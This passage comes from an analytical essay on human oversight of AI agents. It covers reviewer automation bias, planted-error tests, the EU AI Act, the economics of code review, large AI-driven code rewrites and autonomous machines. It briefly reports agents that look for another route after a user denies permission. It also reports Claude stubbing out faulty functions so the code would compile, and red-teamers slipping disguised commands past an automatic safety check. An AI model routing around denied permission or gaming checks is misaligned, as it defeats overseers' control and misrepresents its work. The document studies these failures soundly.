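Real-world use raises similar doubts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do.

Overseers are also poor judges of their own performance. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a fault. Yan's participants felt in control under every arrangement, including the one that stopped the fewest unwanted actions. A better display may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows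 its user. The 12 people in their final study found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Legislators had made human oversight a standard safeguard well before agents were common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

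Green's first objection is that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically for the worse, by detaining people the algorithm recommended for release.

The second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt and shifts blame in the way Elish describes. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

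Green's evidence comes mostly from algorithms that advise officials on uncertain predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot check when making the decision. The objection is weaker where the overseer has a separate way to find the right answer. A clerk can phone a supplier to ask about a new account number, and the missile warning staff in 1980 could check their satellites and radars.

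### What an overseer needs

- **Time.** The overseer must be able to examine each case at the pace at which the agent produces them, including at the end of a shift.
- **Information.** Somebody who approves a short command to run a script has approved whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Reading a customer file and sending an email may both be harmless until the agent does one after the other.
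- **Competence.** In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowing the work mattered more than knowing the tool.
- **Authority.** The overseer must be free to refuse without punishment for the delay, and the refusal must hold. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission.
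- **An action that can still be stopped.** The clerk must refuse a payment before it goes out. Some settings are too fast or distant for anyone to step in.

A weakness in noticing errors, refusing them or refusing in time limits how much harm oversight can prevent. If an overseer notices 60 per cent of serious errors, refuses 80 per cent of those, and makes half of the refusals in time, oversight prevents only 24 per cent of the harm (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5), even though each figure might look tolerable on its own.

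### A test with planted errors

A firm can test whether human oversight would change anything by planting known errors in the overseer's ordinary work. For the payments agent, the firm could run the test as follows.

1. Choose the harm that the clerk is there to prevent, and set a pass mark before seeing any results. A fraud that could ruin the firm needs a higher mark than a duplicate payment.
2. Create false invoices of varying difficulty, some with a new account number and some with a slightly wrong amount. Block them at the bank so that an approval costs nothing.
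3. Mix them into a normal workload, with the usual deadlines, and put some in the last hour of the day.
4. Follow each refusal to the end. Count a success only if the payment would have stayed in the account.
5. Count the genuine payments that the clerk refuses as well. A clerk who refused half of all payments at random would catch about half of the planted errors.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the clerk catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the clerk's true detection rate could be from 67 to 89 per cent. Planting 50 errors at one a day would take ten working weeks. The firm could plant them faster, but a clerk who sees a false invoice every hour is likely to be more alert than one who sees a real fraud twice a year.

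Ordinary records can reveal a failure sooner. An approval rate near 100 per cent is a warning, though not proof, since a perfect clerk would approve 99 per cent of payments if 1 per cent were wrong. Comparing refusals with errors is more useful. If 1 per cent of payments are wrong and the clerk refuses one in 1,000, the clerk catches at most a tenth of the errors.

The other sign is how long each decision takes. Yan's participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which may be enough to read a one-line description. If an invoice, an order and a delivery record come to 400 words, reading them at 240 words a minute takes 100 seconds, or more than five and a half hours for 200 payments. If the log shows six seconds per payment, the clerk is not reading the documents.

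This test is far from routine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74 per cent of 86 agent systems in use rely mainly on human evaluation. But Zou and colleagues, who want people and agents to work together, concede that standard evaluations often ignore the burden on the people.

### Whether to drop, repair or refuse

Anthropic has largely concluded that human oversight can be dropped for routine actions. In August 2026 it began replacing user approval with an automatic check as the default in its coding agent. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test. It missed 116, of which the testers had refused only six. Requiring both the check and a person's approval would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, while constantly interrupting the user.

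That is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command. It is weaker evidence for leaving them out altogether, because the planted commands were obviously dangerous and did not come from an agent trying to get past the check. When Apollo Research attacked the check with disguised examples, the check still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

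*Repairing oversight.* Others think people are checking the wrong things. Anthropic's users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting. Some plans must be rejected for reasons of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people engage with plans. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and watched it work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

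Asking people to review fewer actions can also improve protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which refers 500 actions a day to a tired reviewer can be less safe than one which refers five. In an invented example, a clerk who checks all 200 payments catches 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If a program instead picks out the 20 most suspicious payments, which include 80 per cent of the wrong ones, and the clerk catches 60 per cent of those, the total caught rises to 48 per cent. But the clerk has to use the extra time well. In one of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who still approved 46 per cent of them.

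Green argues that if officials would not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. An agency would have to publish evidence that its oversight works, and get public approval, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Until then, Green would have everyone assume that the oversight fails. Green offers this as an alternative to banning algorithms or letting them run alone. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this proposal, since a semi-autonomous agent with a useless overseer does not provide the control they want. A critic could reply that the standard is unfair because human clerks also pay fraudsters. That is a reason to compare the agent's results with a clerk's, but it does not justify relying on an overseer who catches nothing.

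A failed test shows that the agent was already running without effective human control, but not that this is safe. The firm should therefore ask whether it would accept the agent with no overseer. If the bank's cap and list of payees keep the worst loss affordable, the firm can remove the clerk. Otherwise, it should fix the oversight and test it again, and keep the agent out of the job if the fix fails. A law can follow the same logic by requiring proof of effective control, because requiring only that a person be present protects a formality.

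### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 partly addresses this. It applies to high-risk systems, meaning those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components in certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures suited to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

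Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that this duty remains even though the EU has relaxed its general rule on staff knowledge of AI.

These provisions cover most of what an overseer needs, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a weak remedy, because in research that Green cites, the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

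The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it, citing the late preparation of technical standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system for a listed use that is on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use, so the finance director would probably have no legal duty to run the test.

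## Weighing the value of autonomy against the cost of human review

The law probably doesn't require anyone to check the payments agent's work, so the finance director can employ a clerk to check it only if that would prevent losses greater than the clerk's wages and the cost of delays. Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from software, where agents now write code faster than people can read it.

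### The economic case for removing the reviewer

A firm that removes the reviewer saves more than wages, because review also limits how much the firm gains from a fast agent. Suppose review takes 30 per cent of a job and an agent does the rest ten times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 30 hours of review and seven hours of everything else, so it goes only 2.7 times faster. If review takes a share *r* of the original time and the rest speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

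1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However fast the agent becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3 in this example, unless the reviewer is removed.

| Speed-up of the agent's part | Whole job, review kept | Whole job, review removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 14 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 143 times |

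Keeping the reviewer therefore means giving up larger gains as agents improve. A firm that keeps the reviewer benefits little from the improvement between the second and third rows, while a competitor that drops the reviewer gains another factor of ten.

Agents can also run in large numbers. A programmer who reads 400 lines of code an hour would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to read a million lines of their code. Some projects are affordable only if nobody has to read it all. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to offer ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. But someone who lacks the time or knowledge to negotiate gains much less from such an agent if they have to check every step of a negotiation. And if overseers miss most dangerous actions, as they did in some of the tests described earlier,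 a firm that keeps them gives up speed for very little safety.

The formula counts review only as delay, although a reviewer who catches a mistake early can save days of repair. It also leaves out work that shifts to other people. Scientific American reports that some engineers end up helping colleagues who have produced incomplete software with AI, and that poor AI-written submissions take up the time of volunteers who run open-source projects.

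### What happened when programmers sped up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the cause is uncertain. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times.

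The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

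At the company, neither the share of changes that developers later had to undo nor the rate of quick fixes rose. This is good evidence that a firm can drop a fair amount of human review without a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. AI reviewers had also replaced many of the human ones, so the study doesn't show what happens with no review at all.

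*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. Among operators of agent fleets, the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. These operators already reviewed less than others before they had agents, so agents explain only part of the gap.

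A large increase in code can bring a much smaller increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those using every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more commits, the small units in which programmers save their work. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

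The researchers explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines output from the stage before with new human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage that gives code *X* and human effort *H* equal weight (a simplification of their model), output is

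*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code, human effort and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8, as commits did, and human effort stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. To get much more output, the firm has to add people or redesign the stage to need fewer, and the case for redesigning it is a version of the case for autonomy.

AI developers also report benefits in their own work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The AI systems assist scientists in designing, training and debugging these models, so the lab's progress does not show what agents could do without people.

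### Two large rewrites

The most striking examples of agents working quickly with little supervision are rewrites of existing programs. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's Claude translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at once over 11 days. One copy wrote each piece of code. Two others looked for errors in the change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.

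No person could have read the million new lines in that time, so Sumner relied on the AI reviewers and on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems, and when he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He needed to intervene because, early on, the copies interfered with one another's work. Also, when he asked for code that would compile into a program the computer could run, Claude replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. It stopped only after he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

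LINUX.ORG.RU's *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) cites Sumner's estimates that rewriting Bun from Zig to Rust cost about $165,000 at list prices, and that the alternative would have taken three developers a year. It also reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team says it has fixed.

GitHub rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent more gradually. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and was merged in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that one developer did most of a job that would once have taken a team a year or two. Headlines credited one engineer and 120,000 dollars of AI use, but Jovanović (2026) is sceptical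 of that account in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. The new code has more than 800,000 lines. If all of them were in the 128 pull requests, each averaged over 6,000 lines, so reviewers are unlikely to have read every line closely.

Reading generated code closely adds a lot of time. The programmer Julien Danjou moved a program to Rust, a language he was still learning, in steps of a few hundred lines that he could read in one sitting. He estimates that generating the code alone would have taken a few days, but with review the job took three weeks to a month.

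### Whether review is really the limit

Review clearly held Danjou back, but Bun shows that removing human reviewers may only move the delay elsewhere. The first stable release of the Rust version, announced in *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the new code. Writing took about a tenth of the time from the start of the rewrite to that release. The release also contained many new features and repairs, so the rewrite does not explain the whole wait. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was already using the new code by then, as Willison found in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (2026).

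Still, agents were proposing changes faster than the project could test them, fit them together and decide which ones it wanted. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen reported in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in all by mid-August.

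The need to fit changes into old code may also limit how much AI increases developers' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12 per cent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

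Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months after release. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data do not show which, but faster approval would solve neither problem. The fall from 180 to 30 per cent also does not measure the effect of review alone, because the human work between writing code and releasing it includes deciding what to build and when it is ready.

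A firm can also work much faster while keeping people involved. Google's developers review the 75 per cent of its new code that AI generates, and the company finished one complex migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If the human work on that migration took as long as it would have a year earlier, it accounted for at most a sixth of the original time.

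Before removing a reviewer, a firm should find out where finished work waits. If the work waits days for approval, the economic case for removing the reviewer is strong. If it waits for testing or for customers, the firm would take on extra risk and gain almost nothing.

### What review is worth for the payments agent

Suppose a clerk costs 40 euros an hour and needs three minutes to check a payment properly. Checking all 200 payments takes ten hours a day and costs 400 euros. Suppose also that the agent gets 0.2 per cent of payments wrong and the firm never recovers the money. That is two errors every five days, at an average of 500 euros each, or 200 euros a day. A clerk who catches 80 per cent of the errors saves 160 euros a day but costs 400, so the firm does better without the clerk.

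An additional error of 250,000 euros every 250 working days would raise the expected loss by 1,000 euros a day, of which the clerk would save 800. Full review would then save 960 euros a day, more than it costs. The firm could instead check only the ten riskiest payments, which takes half an hour and costs 20 euros.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Expected saving per day | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
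| Check all 200, no large errors | €400 | €160 | −€240 |
| Check all 200, one large error a year | €400 | €960 | €560 |
| Check ten, which always include the large error | €20 | At least €800 | At least €780 |
| Check ten, which include it half the time | €20 | At least €400 | At least €380 |

If we ignore the small errors it also catches, the selective check beats full review provided the large error is among the ten items checked at least 73 per cent of the time. This is easy to achieve when the error is one huge payment, since the clerk can check the ten largest. It is much harder when a fraudster collects the same sum through 100 invoices of 2,500 euros, none of which stands out.

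The result also depends on the clerk's skill, since full review breaks even only if the clerk catches a third of the errors by value. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and a clerk who caught errors at that rate would save 163 euros a day while costing 400 euros a day.

These are averages, and a small firm might go bankrupt after a single loss of 250,000 euros. Such a firm should pay for more protection than the averages justify. The calculation also leaves out any losses to clients, so a regulator may have reason to require checks that the firm would not choose.

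### Sampling and reversible actions

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer look at. Random sampling is one way to do this. For example, a clerk who checks ten random payments a day would find a wrong one about every ten weeks if the error rate were 0.2 per cent. If the rate rose to 2 per cent, the clerk would find about four a month and could raise the alarm.

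By then, however, the agent would have made about 80 wrong payments. Random sampling shows whether a process is getting worse, but it does little to stop any one error. A sample of ten payments out of 200 has only a 5 per cent chance of including the one that ruins the firm. Selecting payments by risk works better against that error, but a fraudster who learns the rule can stay just below its threshold. A firm can use the rule to choose most of the payments it reviews and pick the rest at random.

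Another approach is to make actions reversible, so that people need to review them only when something goes wrong. The firm could hold payments to new accounts for three days, and a software team could keep the old version of a program ready to restore. This fails if nobody notices the problem in time. In the earlier example of a forged invoice, the real supplier did not ask for its money for two weeks, by which time a three-day hold would have expired. Some effects also cannot be undone, such as a leak of customer data by a faulty program.

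### Machine checking

A program can check every action an agent takes, at any hour, without tiring. Whether it can replace a human reviewer depends on the standard it checks the work against and on whether the agent can change that standard.

Using a second AI system as the reviewer is the easiest option. More than 12,000 organisations have GitHub's AI automatically review every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Such reviewers find serious faults. One of Bun's AI reviewers found that a piece of code released memory that another part of the program was still using, although the code compiled and looked plausible. But when the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same fault both times.

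Tests give a firmer standard if the agent didn't write them. Microsoft's .NET team used a coding agent for ten months and found that about two-thirds of the lines it added were tests, and that such tests may treat wrong behaviour as correct, according to daily.dev's summary. Bun's tests were older than the rewrite, which made them more trustworthy, but they still missed some of the faults. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why such thorough tests had not caught the old version's bugs, according to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026). The question is fair, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Sumner answers that Rust itself rules out many memory errors that the tests had missed, so the new version has a check that the old one lacked.

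Comparing a new program's output with an old one's is an even stricter check. In February 2026 Willison quoted a programmer who had used agents to produce 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The programmer required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, and found no new faults. People still chose what to translate and in what order. The method requires a working old version, and it copies any mistakes in that version.

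Computer-checked proofs come closest to eliminating the need for human review. In a system such as Lean, every step of a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Even if an untrusted agent writes a million-line proof, a person has to check only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

The same method works for software. A developer could prove that the payment program never pays the same invoice number twice, whatever instructions the agent sends. But a proof guarantees only the exact property proved. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order. The payment program could still pay the same bill twice if a fraudster sent it again under a new number.

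Most work also has no exact statement to prove. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, where agents may soon propose more ideas than researchers can test. A program can confirm that an invoice matches the order and that the sums are right, but it can't prove that the supplier has changed its bank account, so somebody still has to phone the supplier to check.

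## Deciding what to do where no human can supervise

Some machines have to act before a person could intervene, because they are too far away, out of contact or too fast. A blanket ban on fully autonomous agents is hardest to defend in these cases, since hardly anyone wants to forbid a Mars rover or an implanted defibrillator that shocks a patient's heart while the patient is unconscious. Definitions of full autonomy that exempt systems working within fixed limits avoid banning such machines, but the exemption makes sense only if the limits can replace human supervision.

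### Too far away to steer

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. Suppose the delay is 20 minutes each way and an operator sees a rock in a picture from NASA's Perseverance rover. A command to stop would arrive at least 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, the rover could have driven another 100 metres by then.

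NASA first let an AI system control a spacecraft in May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the Remote Agent ran parts of the Deep Space 1 mission. Operators gave it goals for a period, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine. The software made its own timetable, carried it out, diagnosed faults and made a new plan if the old one failed. People had written the operating rules and the model of the spacecraft beforehand, and operators could disable the Remote Agent with a single command.

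Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) point out in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that nobody could step in between the Remote Agent making a plan and carrying it out. The team therefore relied on tests, and found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. Even so, about 20 hours into the flight experiment, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine on time because two parts of the program were each waiting for the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of chances.

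The spacecraft was in no danger, so the controllers had time to investigate before they stopped the experiment. The team wrote a fix, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, they allowed a new six-hour trial with the old software, and that trial met the remaining objectives.

Perseverance has a narrower job. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover drove about five kilometres in 31 Martian days in 2022, and that its navigation software planned 94.8 per cent of the driving. People chose the overall route and set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart, and the software planned the path between them. The software recognises the shape of the ground but not what it is made of, so people also had to mark sand traps and other places to avoid.

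On one drive, the rover had to pass between two craters that its operators had marked as forbidden. It had covered about 470 metres in three days without a fresh position check, and its position estimate had become too uncertain for it to find a path guaranteed to avoid both zones. It stopped and waited, as the operators had expected it might.

Language models are now used in this work, but on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, for which Anthropic's Claude chose the waypoints. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, used its least predictable software at the stage when people had the most time to check it. Its engineers ran the commands through a simulation before sending them. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the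 engineers made only minor changes. At one narrow passage, they adjusted the route because ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples more clearly.

### Out of contact under the ice

Caves, jammed radio links and deep water can cut a machine off from its operators even when it is close by. Autosub2, an uncrewed British research submarine, surveyed the sea beneath floating ice, where it could not get a satellite position. Its ship could not track it on long trips. Scientists programmed its route and depth limits in advance.

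The vehicle had one simple response to an obstacle. If its sonar showed something closing in at less than 100 metres, or if it had less than 50 metres of water to move in, it went back one kilometre and tried again on a track up to 500 metres to one side. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (2008) reports that in August 2004, while returning from a 24-hour mission off Greenland, the vehicle met a deep ice keel that had drifted across its route.

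Six months later, Autosub2 disappeared under 250 metres of Antarctic ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea, and nobody could recover it to find out why (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged that an abort command was as likely a cause as a loss of power. The vehicle was slightly buoyant, so if its motor stopped in open water, it would float to the surface. Under an ice shelf, it would float up against the ice and stay there, so a fallback that was safe in open water could mean losing the vehicle.

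The inquiry also criticised the developers for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk. A risk assessment for the successor vehicle, Autosub3, estimated a 20 to 23 per cent chance of losing it over all the missions scientists wanted, depending on the sea ice. The assessment assumed that before each mission the vehicle would run for tens of kilometres where a ship could still recover it. Autosub3 completed six missions under another Antarctic ice shelf by the end of January 2009. *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (2009) notes that any significant failure would have meant losing a vehicle worth millions of euros.

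### Too fast to follow

Stock trading shows what can go wrong when a machine is nearby and in contact but acts too quickly for people to supervise. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and chose where to send them. On 1 August 2012, the router malfunctioned while processing 212 small orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

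The account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused an old setting that switched it on. The function had once counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders that the market had already filled.

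People had several chances to notice the error. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about it before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Senior staff then saw a large volume of shares building up in an internal account, but the screen did not show the account's limit and its figures lagged during heavy trading. While orders were still going out, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

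Knight's failure was only partly due to speed. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one by one, but 45 minutes was plenty of time to disconnect it. Knight lost roughly ten million dollars a minute, so stopping the router even after five minutes would have avoided most of the loss. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

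An automatic limit would have worked much faster. The internal account had a limit of two million dollars, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about 6.65 billion dollars of unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Exchanges use a similar safeguard, called a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a sharp fall in prices to give people time to work out what is happening.

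### Why most people accept some of these machines

| System | Goal | Weakness in the preparation | Effect of stopping | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Complete a list of spacecraft tasks | Tests missed a rare timing fault | Controllers take over | NASA |
| Perseverance | Reach the next waypoint | Software cannot recognise loose sand | Rover waits | NASA |
| Autosub2 | Follow a survey route | No formal risk assessment | Vehicle may be lost under the ice | Its owners and scientists |
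| Knight's router | Fill customers' orders | Untested old code, no automatic stop | Orders wait | Knight and other investors |

All four had narrow goals, so a narrow goal is not enough. But it does make the other safeguards easier to build, because engineers can test a system much more thoroughly if they know what it is supposed to do. Knight's router had a simple job, but Knight had not tested the version of the function that ran and failed.

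A safe fallback matters more when no human can supervise the machine. The Perseverance rover can stop almost anywhere and lose only time, and Knight Capital could have stopped its trading router and delayed some orders. Stopping is less useful for a submarine under ice, and a defibrillator that shut off whenever it was uncertain could let its patient die. For machines like these, engineers have to work out in advance the least harmful action for each situation, which is harder than adding an off-switch.

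The public probably tolerates unsupervised machines mostly because no bystanders are at risk. Scientists could accept a one-in-five chance of losing Autosub3 because they and their funders would bear the loss, but nobody would accept those odds for a driverless bus. Knight's errors moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, so some investors who had no dealings with Knight got worse prices.

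### Supervision moved to an earlier time

These machines are better evidence for supervision in advance than for full autonomy. Before Perseverance drove, its operators decided where it should go, which areas it must avoid and what it should do if it could not find a safe path. At the start of each planning shift, an analyst reviewed the latest data and decided whether it was safe to keep driving. The rover was semi-autonomous because it steered itself for hours or days, but within limits its operators had set.

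Whether supervision is possible also depends on the decision. A person can supervise if they can notice a problem, decide what to do and get a command to the machine before the harm becomes irreversible. A rover's operators have time to choose next week's route, but not to steer the rover around a rock just ahead.

People who supervise an agent in advance can prepare only for the kinds of trouble they think of. The Remote Agent's testers worked carefully but still missed the timing fault. This had no serious consequences because the fault did no quick damage and controllers were still in contact. If either had been different, good preparation might not have been enough.

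The method also works poorly for agents built on language models. The Remote Agent followed explicit rules, so its testers could identify 25 moments when the structure of its plans would change, and wrote 88 tests around them. They found that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times and prepared a procedure for that case. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for a language model that reads whatever it finds on the internet. Supervising such an agent in advance has to rely mainly on limits outside the model, such as a bank's cap on payments.

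Some future missions may need more freedom than this. Anthropic imagines probes that travel beneath the ice of moons such as Europa and choose their own course through the oceans there. Engineers know too little about those places to fix a route, and signals to distant parts of the solar system could take hours. Banning such probes would give up a great deal of knowledge to prevent very little harm. This justifies an exception to a categorical ban, but the exception depends on nobody being nearby to hurt, so it does not support giving a similar agent free use of the internet.

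### When competition creates the speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that people trade shares in millionths of a second because of how the market is designed, not because physics requires it. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news changes what a share is worth, the first trader to react can buy from anyone who has not yet updated an old price. A tiny lead wins the whole trade, so firms keep spending money to be slightly faster than one another.

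The three economists propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then settle them together at a single price. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster would then rarely gain anything, so traders would have to compete on price. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues add that today's markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast, and that settling orders in batches should make brief, sudden crashes less likely.

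When millionths of a second decide who gets a trade, a firm can lose business by running even an automatic safety check. The proposal would reduce that penalty for caution, though a tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to approve a trade.

The same pressure can remove human checks from slower work. Suppose two rival firms share a market worth ten million euros a year. If only one drops its human check, it becomes faster and takes eight million, leaving its rival two. Dropping the check also costs a firm one million a year in accidents. One firm's yearly earnings, in millions of euros, would be:

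| | Rival keeps its check | Rival drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its check | 5 | 2 |
| Firm drops its check | 7 | 4 |

Each firm earns more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. But if both drop it, each earns four million instead of five. A manager at either firm could honestly say that it cannot afford supervision alone, although the two firms could easily afford it together. A rule requiring both to keep the check would leave each a million better off.

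Speed often benefits customers, though this example assumes it only moves them from one firm to the other. The SEC counts faster execution and some lower costs among the advantages of automated trading. But the benefit shrinks as delays get shorter. Settling a trade in a second instead of a day helps an ordinary investor far more than saving another thousandth of a second. A firm that wants to drop a check should be able to say who besides itself gains from the extra speed.

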